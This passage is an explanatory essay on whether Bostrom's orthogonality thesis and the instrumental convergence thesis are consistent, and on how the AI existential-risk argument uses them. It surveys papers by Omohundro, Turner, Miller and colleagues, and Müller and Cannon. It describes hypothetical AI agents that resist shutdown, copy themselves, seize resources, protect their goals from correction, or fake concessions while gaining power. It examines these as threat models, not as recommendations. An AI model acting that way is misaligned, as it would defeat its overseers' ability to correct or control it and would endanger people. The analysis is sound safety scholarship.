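# Are the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis consistent with each other?

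## What do the two theses say, and how does the risk argument use them?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that minds with very different ultimate aims will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named both claims and gave them their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He had artificial agents in mind, above all a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both claims have since become premises in a well-known argument that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

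The two theses seem hard to reconcile, because if a superintelligence could want anything at all, it seems strange to claim to know what it would do. Several philosophers have argued, on more careful grounds, that the risk argument cannot have both theses in the form it needs. Much of the dispute depends on small qualifying words.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the everyday example of money, which people want for the things it buys. Someone saving to help famine victims and someone saving to own vintage cars have quite different final goals, but they can save in much the same way.

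The standard example in the AI literature is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Steel, electricity and its own continued operation are instrumental goals, and it would give up any of them if that meant more paperclips. Bostrom also describes an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such machines differ most clearly from people in how they value survival. Most people value staying alive for its own sake as well as for what it lets them do, while an artificial agent might place no final value on its survival and still have a reason to keep running.

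### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point would represent a possible agent.

The hedge "more or less any" allows for a few exceptions, none of which rules out a goal for being immoral or pointless. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may also need enough processing power to integrate a goal with its decision-making before it counts as having that goal. Some combinations of intelligence and goal would be unstable in a mind that can modify itself. For example, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

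The words "in principle" make the thesis a claim about possibility. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The thesis therefore doesn't tell us how probable it is that a real system will have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges a "switcheroo" in which people defend the possibility and then assume the likelihood. This is a fair warning, since the two claims need separate support, but some defenders of the risk argument do state them separately. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, first gives the "in principle" claim, then adds that systems built with current methods can in practice end up with an enormous variety of goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. That addition is an empirical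 claim about training methods, which arguments about conceivable minds cannot establish.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, to mean something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To show how much this leaves out, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might plan perfectly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

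David Hume's view of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. He thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every truth about what is good without being motivated to act on it. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not want the thesis to depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

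### The instrumental convergence thesis

The second thesis is that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals. If Anyone Builds It compares them to fuel stops, which nearly all drivers have to make, whatever their destination. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher compares them to what Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution, such as eyesight, which is useful in so many environments that it has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages.

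The instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of final goals, but not all of them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin warns that describing one peculiar goal that gives an agent no reason to do anything dangerous does not refute the thesis. An agent whose sole aim is to destroy itself immediately has no use for long-term survival, and the thesis allows for that. Just before the definition, however, Bostrom makes a much stronger claim when he writes of objectives that help with "almost any final goal". A wide range could still leave out a large share of possible goals, or most of the goals that engineers would try to build in.

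The idea of instrumental convergence is older than the term. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, gives the reasoning step by step. A goal-seeking system gains from improving its own software and hardware, because a better algorithm benefits it for the rest of its existence. But a careless change that shifted its goals would last just as long, so the system has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to clarify its goals.

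Omohundro thinks this process ends in a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. Agents whose preferences don't fit a utility function are vulnerable to loss. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money on every leg without ever ending up better off by their own lights. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that are already being exploited, whereas a system that inspects its own design could look for all of them. Once the system has a utility function, it will protect that function from change except in a few unusual cases, because a different function would direct its later behaviour towards different outcomes. It will also protect itself and acquire space, time, matter and free energy.

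Omohundro's main example is a chess robot. He says that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument for self-protection. A machine built to play good chess can't play once somebody switches it off, so it should try to stay on. This "should" is weaker than the 2008 prediction because it concerns what the robot has reason to do, and a further step is needed to conclude that the robot will do it.

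Bostrom keeps the underlying idea and drops the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because it averts trouble, he notes, and nobody would credit them with a tax-filing drive. His own list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's:

- Survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.
- Goal preservation. An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later on if it still has them. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, which might copy itself or switch bodies freely. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.
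- Self-improvement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, and better technology gets more out of the same inputs. Both have costs, so an agent with reliable advisers might not bother. The sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.
- Resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defences for a goal that looks modest.

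The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many of these goals, perhaps all, are forms of power or ways to get it. For this reason, recent versions of the risk argument tend to be framed in terms of power-seeking rather than the lists of goals that Bostrom and Omohundro gave. Resources matter most to the risk argument because humans and the planet they live on are made of matter that an AI could use.

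### The risk argument

*The Superintelligent Will* stops short of a full argument for catastrophe. Bostrom ends it with a warning against counting on an agent's instrumental goals to keep its conduct safe. He built the larger case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and its conclusion concerns existential risk. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), a commentary on the book, quotes his definition of the term: a risk of the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Authors divide up the argument differently. With its working parts showing, it goes roughly like this:

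1. People may well build a superintelligent agent, and they could not control it by force once it existed.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee good final goals. (Orthogonality thesis)
3. It is hard to give such an agent the final goals its builders intend, or to be confident before its release that they have succeeded.
4. So a superintelligent agent may well have final goals that give human welfare little or no weight.
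5. For a wide range of such goals, the agent would do better by surviving, keeping its goals, acquiring vast resources and removing threats, and so it would be likely to pursue these things. (Instrumental convergence thesis)
6. A superintelligent agent that pursued them would probably succeed, and humanity would die or lose control of its future.
7. So building a superintelligent agent poses an existential risk.

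Orthogonality, step 2 of the argument, blocks an objection. Without it, someone could accept that alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers want it to want) is hard and still expect a good outcome, on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent system would see for itself what is right. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, is aimed at people who feel that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". Armstrong counts the paper a success if it makes them produce an argument. But orthogonality alone gives no reason for alarm. The "may well" in step 4 depends on step 3, and Tarsney, who makes the difficulty of alignment a separate premise, is unsure whether that premise is true.

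The risk argument uses the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why a superintelligence with a seemingly harmless goal could be dangerous. Suppose its builders mistakenly create one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. According to Bostrom, it would still have reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited physical resources for its computations and to eliminate anything that might interfere. It could cooperate with people for as long as that yielded more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected more digits from destroying them. It would not need to hate humans to do this. Without step 5, the argument covers only agents whose final goals are hostile or would happen to do vast damage when achieved.

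Other versions of the risk argument use the two theses differently. Joe Carlsmith's version, as presented in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), has no premise that names orthogonality. It starts from the feasibility of powerful AI agents and the incentives to build them, then moves to the difficulty of aligning them, and from there to power-seeking, human disempowerment and catastrophe. Thorstad reads the claims about alignment and power-seeking as both relying on instrumental convergence.

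### Three questions in one

Asking whether the two theses are consistent can mean asking whether both could logically be true at once. The worry is that an agent's instrumental reasons depend on its goals, so if its goals could be anything, there may be nothing informative to say about its reasons. Sharadin spells out this argument and rejects it as too quick, because some actions might serve nearly every goal.

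A stricter question is whether both theses are true when their key terms keep the same meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a related problem: in their two-premise version of the risk argument, "intelligence" has to mean one thing for superintelligence to escape human control and another for orthogonality to hold. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality when he states the orthogonality thesis, so if they are right, intelligence in that sense does not require goal preservation, one of the main items on the convergence list.

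Even if both theses are true and their terms keep the same meaning throughout, they may not, together with the other premises, support the conclusion about existential risk. Sharadin argues that, on the leading philosophical accounts of what it is for an action to promote a goal, it is false that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost every goal. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the stronger claim that they will pursue it to catastrophic lengths, and finds the stronger claim unsupported. Tarsney is more sympathetic and sees some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he doubts that it predicts much about agents whose final goals are unknown, except where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

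## Can both theses be true at once?

Both theses can be true at once, at least as Bostrom stated them. We can show that two claims are consistent by describing one situation in which both are true, and a very small one is enough here.

### Two doors

Suppose the world can turn out in only three ways, A, B and C, and that an agent's final goal is a strict ranking of them, with no ties. The agent faces two doors. The narrow door leads to A, whatever the agent does afterwards. The wide door rules out A but lets the agent choose between B and C. There are six possible rankings:

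| Ranking, best to worst | Better door | Outcome the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Narrow | A |
| A, C, B | Narrow | A |
| B, A, C | Wide | B |
| B, C, A | Wide | B |
| C, A, B | Wide | C |
| C, B, A | Wide | C |

Agents with four of the six rankings choose the wide door. None of them wants the wide door for its own sake, and they go different ways once they are through it. Going through it is an instrumental goal that serves most of the final goals in the model.

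The model represents intelligence as planning skill, s, which is the chance that an agent picks the door that suits its ranking. It runs from 1/2 for an agent that guesses to 1 for an agent that never errs. If agents with all six rankings exist in equal numbers at every level of skill, orthogonality holds in the model without exception, and convergence holds for most goals. The expected share of agents that take the wide door is (1 + s)/3, which rises from a half among the guessers to two thirds among the perfect planners. Better planners are therefore more predictable as a group, even though the mix of goals is the same at every level. Bostrom makes the same point in general terms when he says that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons.

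Although an agent could want anything, we can still say something about what it will do. An outsider who knows nothing about an agent's ranking can bet on the wide door at two to one, but has no grounds for betting on B over C.

Adding outcomes behind the wide door increases the share of strict rankings that favour it. With one outcome behind the narrow door and nine behind the wide one, 90% of strict rankings favour the wide door. With ninety-nine behind the wide door, 99% do. The share never reaches 100%, because some rankings always put the narrow door's outcome on top.

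Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a far more general result. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. If the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The doors illustrate such a symmetry. Swapping A and B in any ranking that favours the narrow door produces a ranking that favours the wide one, and swapping A and C produces another. Each ranking that favours the narrow door therefore has two counterparts that favour the wide one. Turner and colleagues find the symmetries they need in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

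The majority depends on treating B and C as separate outcomes. Someone who combines them as "not A" gets two rankings, one favoring each door, and no majority. How we count or weight goals greatly affects prediction, but not whether the theses are consistent, because consistency requires only one situation in which both are true.

### Where stronger versions collide

If the convergence thesis covered every goal instead of most goals, it would contradict unrestricted orthogonality. Universal convergence is the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent has reason to stay in existence, gather resources and so on. Unrestricted orthogonality is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If any goal is possible, then one possible superintelligence wants only to be off from this moment on, so it has no reason to stay in existence, and another wants only to own nothing,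 so it has no reason to gather resources.

The clear counterexamples to universal convergence are agents that want to be off now, with no concern for what happens later, or to own nothing at any time. An agent that wants to stay off forever, by contrast, might first spend years making sure that nobody could restart it, and an agent that wants to die penniless could get rich before then. Unrestricted orthogonality implies that, for any means that supposedly serves every goal, there could be an agent whose final goal is never to use that means. It therefore rules out universal convergence for every item on the list.

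Unrestricted orthogonality has its own problems. Armstrong says in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if "taken literally". One of his examples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement for a reasoning system is, roughly, a true statement that the system cannot prove, so the agent could not achieve its goal if it became that version. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult.

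These exclusions help universal convergence only on self-improvement. An agent that wants to be less efficient is an obvious counterexample to the claim that every agent has reason to improve itself, and Armstrong's restricted thesis excludes that agent. But the restricted thesis still allows an agent that wants to own nothing, because that goal is simple and doesn't mention intelligence. The claim that every agent has reason to acquire resources is therefore incompatible even with this cautious version of orthogonality.

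This matters less than it might seem, because the main proponents of instrumental convergence don't claim it is universal. Bostrom reads Omohundro as saying that all advanced AI systems are *likely* to have the basic drives, and Omohundro's definition allows for designers who deliberately counteract them. Bostrom's own looser phrase, "almost any final goal", is also compatible with orthogonality, as the version with a hundred outcomes shows, and would contradict it only without the "almost".

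The word "convergence" also causes some confusion. In the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong uses it for the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He means final goals, and that kind of convergence does contradict orthogonality. Armstrong points out that a critic of orthogonality needs only the weaker claim of "incompleteness", that there are some goals no superintelligence we design could have. Instrumental convergence implies neither claim, because agents that use the same means can have different final goals.

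### Agents that change their own goals

The agents in the doors model can't rewrite their own rankings, but a capable machine might. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that such a machine would sometimes have instrumental reasons to do so. If they are right, the instrumental strategies that agents converge on can include giving up part of a final goal, and some combinations of goal and intelligence won't last.

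They distinguish a weak and a strong version of orthogonality. On the weak version, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is compatible in at least one environment. On the strong version, more or less any pairing is compatible in every environment. Their examples count only against the strong version.

For example, suppose an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities) wants Alice to play Nice rather than Mean, and promises her a reward for it. Once Alice has played Nice, giving her the reward would only leave the AGI worse off. Alice expects the AGI to break its promise, so she plays Mean. Now suppose the AGI can visibly rewrite its utility function so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word. Alice can then trust the promise and play Nice, so the AGI does better by the standard of its *old* utility function.

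Threats have the same structure. Omohundro had suggested that an agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and then reveal this desire to deter an attacker. Miller and colleagues extend the idea to bargaining and blackmail. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would visibly rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. Similarly, a blackmailer has less reason to target an agent that visibly hates giving in.

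These changes wouldn't always make the machine more honest. Suppose the AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows the AGI can't lie, the AGI will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it half the time. If the attacker knows the AGI can lie, its announcements carry no information, and the attacker settles for raiding the surrounding fields, which the AGI may well prefer.

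A referee asked why an AGI would change its goal when it could keep the goal and adopt whatever behaviour serves it best. The paper answers with an example in which a villain holds a gun to your head and can scan your brain for your utility function. Unless you change it, he will shoot you and then destroy everything you value. Changing your utility function is then part of the best behaviour, because the villain can see whether you have done it. Outside odd cases, an AGI has such a reason to change its goal only if it cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can observe at least part of its utility function.

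The effect could be large under fierce competition. Miller and colleagues imagine many AGIs with the same technology, fighting over the resources they need to survive, where being slightly less competitive than one's neighbours means death. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for instance by being a trustworthy ally. If a higher p brings in more resources, and the AGIs can't agree to limit it, competition pushes p towards one and the share left for their original goals shrinks towards zero. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. Instrumental reasoning would then have made their final goals converge, which does contradict orthogonality.

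Miller and colleagues present this last step only as a possibility. They note that agents with similar goals would find it easier to cooperate, which would ease the competition that was making their goals converge. Different niches might also reward different utility functions. And an agent that changes its goals can protect itself by adding a clause against any later change that would leave it worse off by the standard of its original goals.

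It is unclear whether these cases count against orthogonality. The paper acknowledges that most could instead be read as counterexamples to goal preservation. It treats them as evidence against strong orthogonality because a smarter AGI would understand game theory better, so its goals would come to depend on its intelligence. That is a fair reason, but it concerns how a pairing of intelligence and goals changes over time. The AGI in the paper's opening story starts out caring only about paperclips, and nothing in the story makes that starting point impossible.

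A referee raises another doubt in the published reports. Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts on the policy it would have wanted to adopt in advance, so in at least some cases it could keep its promises and resist threats without changing its utility function. The referee suggests that an AGI might prefer switching to this theory over changing its goals, which would undermine the argument. Miller and colleagues chose not to address the point, so their conclusion holds only for agents that use more conventional decision theories.

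Miller and colleagues themselves say that their cases give little comfort about risk. They expect an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent to leave its goals alone, because it has no need to win anyone's trust, and the risk argument is mostly about such an AGI. A weaker AGI might make real concessions while it gains power, but faking them, if it could, would serve its original goals better. The referee adds that if AGIs bargain their way to a shared set of goals, the goals each one starts with matter a great deal, and humanity would in effect have no say if a paperclip maximizer represented it. Miller and colleagues added the word "strong" to the preprint's title partly to prevent misreadings on this point.

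### Possibility, stability and likelihood

Much of this becomes easier to sort out once we separate three claims that go under the name of orthogonality:

- Possibility: for more or less any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.
- Stability: such an agent would keep that goal as it learned, acted and improved itself.
- Likelihood: knowing that an agent is highly intelligent tells us very little about which final goals it probably has.

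Armstrong defends the possibility claim and says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. Miller and colleagues question stability. If most agents have reason to preserve their goals, instrumental convergence supports stability, and unusual pairings of goals and intelligence will tend to persist. If many agents also have reason to change their goals to become trustworthy or hard to threaten, convergence makes those pairings less stable. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats both theses as parts of a single theory of AI motivation and expects final goals to change rarely or never outside special game-theoretic situations.

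Even if both theses are true, they don't establish how a typical agent is likely to behave. In the doors example, suppose there are 1,000 agents, all perfect planners. Their builders like outcome A and have succeeded in making 996 of them rank it first. The other four each have a different one of the remaining four rankings. Every ranking still occurs alongside perfect planning, so the orthogonality thesis holds. Four of the six rankings still favour the wide door, so the instrumental convergence thesis holds too. But only four of the 1,000 agents go through that door, so anyone who used the theses to predict that a typical agent would choose it would be badly wrong.

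This is why the charge of a "switcheroo" from possibility to likelihood deserves a proper test. The language does give grounds for the charge, since people often use "orthogonal" in statistics to mean uncorrelated, and the abstract of *General purpose intelligence* describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other". But Armstrong's advice to AI designers is modest. He expects real teams to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, and perhaps to miss it, or to hit it and find that it wasn't what they wanted. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

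Bostrom is similarly careful in concluding that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom. He adds that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

The charge applies better to the short version of the risk argument that Müller and Cannon set out. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. If "risk" means a probability worth worrying about, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise about goals is only about what could happen. Häggström, who defends the argument, thinks this short version captures an important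 part of how many researchers in the field reason.

Longer versions, such as the seven-step argument and Carlsmith's, avoid the slide by including a separate premise that alignment is difficult. That premise may be false, but disputing it requires arguments about engineering and training.

### How strong the theses need to be

Since the theses are consistent, a critic has to show that the versions we have good reason to believe are too weak for the risk argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. The risk argument requires only that a few dangerous goals be possible, but it also requires more than possibility. There must be a real chance that builders would produce an agent with one of those goals and that the agent would keep it long enough to act.

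Something similar is true of convergence. Thorstad splits Bostrom's definition into Goal Realization (certain means would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue those means). He says the risk argument needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that these agents would pursue those means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Counting rankings in the doors model establishes only Goal Realization. To draw conclusions about what agents do, the model assumes that each agent has a single ranking and acts on it as well as it can. The model can't show whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true, because neither door leads to harm.

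The risk argument could therefore hold even if convergence applied to only a minority of possible goals, as long as builders were likely enough to produce agents with such goals. It would fail if convergence applied to every goal in the table but meant only that agents would have a modest interest in staying switched on and having enough resources.

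## Does the argument need two different meanings of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon think the argument needs two different meanings of "intelligence". Their paper, published online in the philosophy journal *Ratio* in July 2021, examines the short version of the risk argument, which has one premise about losing control of AI and one about its goals. They argue that each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence and that no single kind makes both true.

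The argument's two premises are the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon don't list instrumental convergence as a premise, and they never say it contradicts orthogonality. They bring it in later, when they ask how an AI that only works out how to achieve a given goal could become dangerous. If they are right about that step, the agents that discover convergent instrumental goals are not the agents that orthogonality is true of, but the risk argument needs one agent to be both.

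### The charge of invalidity

The singularity claim is the premise about losing control. Müller and Cannon trace it to I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Müller and Cannon take the intelligence in this argument to be a greater amount of human intelligence, which they call general intelligence.

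In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to a given goal, or instrumental intelligence. The standard model comes from decision theory. An agent has a utility function, estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A more intelligent agent makes better estimates and finds better actions, but its utility function doesn't change.

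With the two senses marked, the argument reads:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises on this reading. They object that the conclusion doesn't follow.

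Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, it doesn't follow that whatever holds for the part holds for the whole. Müller and Cannon anticipate that inference and rightly reject it. Leg strength, for example, is part of being a good swimmer, and someone with legs of any strength can be terrified of water. It doesn't follow that a champion swimmer can be terrified of water, because the other qualities that make a champion conflict with that fear. General intelligence might likewise include some further ability that rules out certain goals. Pointing out the ambiguity doesn't settle whether it does, so Müller and Cannon go on to try each meaning in both premises.

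### Intelligence that can question its goals

Suppose first that "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis then looks false, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. People do this, often when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Standard accounts of moral responsibility require a similar ability to respond to reasons for and against an action, including moral ones. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do at least as much.

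Müller and Cannon consider several ways to resist this, such as claiming that no goal is better than any other or that an AI might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. In their view, each relies on a large assumption that needs its own defence.

But the human evidence is not enough to support Müller and Cannon's argument. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so a counterexample has to be a combination of intelligence and goal that could not exist. People sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that general intelligence permits revision. Müller and Cannon also need to show that general intelligence makes some goals impossible to have, or at least to keep.

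Part of the trouble is that they read the thesis as a much stronger claim. According to them, it "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". The same reading came up on the forum LessWrong, where they had posted the paper for criticism. They say a purely instrumental AI could not have certain thoughts, including that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. A user called VCM, evidently Müller, explained that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, as pleasure and the absence of pain. He wrote that readers didn't have to agree with the thought, only to find it worth considering, "but on our interpretation the orthogonality thesis says that one cannot consider this".

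Bostrom's thesis contains no such ban. Dung, in the fullest later reply in a philosophy journal, points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. Similarly, a grandmaster can fully understand suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose all their pieces, without wanting to play it.

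### Intelligence that can see past the chessboard

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis holds. Müller and Cannon grant that an AI might be superintelligent in this sense, but they doubt that it would be dangerous. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games better than any person, and neither threatens humanity. A chess program can find superb moves without any information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

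Such a machine becomes a threat only if it starts considering other things. Müller and Cannon use a later version of Omohundro's chess example, in which the computer seeks resources and its own survival. It might also study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest course is to redirect all energy supplies to itself or kill everyone.

In their view, this computer becomes an existential risk only because it can step outside the frame of chess moves. A frame, as they use the term, is roughly what counts as relevant to the problem at hand. They regard moving between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence. People do this all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

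Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier has to follow orders, fight and stay alive, and this problem stays much the same throughout the battle. He may be very good at solving it. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events change what matters, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that calling both of them "problem solvers" hides the difference between doing well within one frame and working out which of many frames to use.

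The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot that fetches coffee. He argues that nobody needs to build self-preservation into the robot, because it will realise that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon focus on the word "realise". They ask why a robot that can see that its survival is relevant to fetching the coffee would not also see that it is relevant to ask whether its goals are any good. They write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

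An AI that thinks only within its task keeps its goals but isn't much of a threat. One that can think beyond its task is a threat, but on this view it can also question its goals, so the orthogonality thesis no longer applies to it.

### What a Go player could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate the supposedly arbitrary line with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary system with superhuman instrumental intelligence and the single goal of winning at Go. They list fourteen thoughts, four of which are supposed to be accessible to the system: that it could win by bribing its human opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too.

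The other ten are supposed to be out of its reach. Among them are these:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility.
- Other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.
- Stabbing a human hurts them, so other things being equal it should be avoided.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
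- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.

Müller and Cannon are right that it would be very strange if a mind clever enough to think of the bank robbery could not even consider that stabbing hurts. It is less clear that defenders of the risk argument have to disagree.

Two months after the paper came out, Häggström replied that both premises of the risk argument need only instrumental intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

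This part of the reply is too quick, because even if every part of intelligence is useful for reaching goals, some part of it might still tend to change them. A hunter's eyesight helps him find deer, but one day he may see something that makes him give up hunting.

Häggström's better point is that "accessible" has two meanings. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent would also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider any thought that people can. But the thought that the moon is made of green cheese becomes less strongly accessible as an agent becomes more intelligent, because the thought is false and more intelligent agents are better at rejecting falsehoods.

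He then argues that some of the ten thoughts are false from AlphaGo+++'s perspective. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, its utility is zero, and an intelligent Go player will see this.

The distinction is sound, but this use of it works only if the words change meaning depending on who is thinking. If "utility" in the thought about killing all humans also means pleasure minus pain, the thought may well be true, and a good reasoner ought to reach it whatever it cares about. Häggström also considers this reading and grants that the AI could work out such a truth, but he holds that it would then reply, in effect, "so what?" and carry on with its plan.

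So on the reading that Müller and Cannon seem to have in mind, the Go player can access at least some of the ten thoughts even in the strong sense, but they don't motivate it. Being motivated by a thought is a third relation an agent can have to it, and the one that matters here. Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and act on. Without something like that, adding true beliefs to AlphaGo+++ gives it more to reason with but doesn't change its aim.

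The fourteen thoughts can also be sorted non-arbitrarily, by how each bears on winning at Go. The four in the first group plainly do. Several in the second group do as well, so Müller and Cannon have attributed the wrong list to their opponents. Omohundro's own argument about the traveller who goes in circles gives an agent an instrumental reason to prefer consistent goals. Miller and colleagues describe machines that would gain from caring about their promises. Even the fact that stabbing hurts matters to a player whose opponent might call the police. A single-minded Go player would find these thoughts useful, but not the thought that some things are more important than Go, unless "important" already meant something to it apart from Go.

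One reader in the LessWrong discussion tried to show what such single-mindedness would be like from the inside. In the scenario, everyone else alive is in a secret prison, and you are in a lifelike simulation, surrounded by figures who look human but feel nothing. Everyone will go free if white wins a game of Go being played somewhere, and will be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe the figure playing black, avoid being switched off and gather all the influence you could, without worrying about whether it was honourable, though you could still think all fourteen thoughts.

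The example counts against the suggestion that only a limited mind could behave like AlphaGo+++. It doesn't show that a mind could want to win at Go for its own sake, because winning is only an instrumental goal when you are playing to save the prisoners.

### Broad is not the same as reflective

In their pair of terms, Müller and Cannon conflate two differences between minds: how wide a range of problems a mind can handle, and whether it ever evaluates its own final goals.

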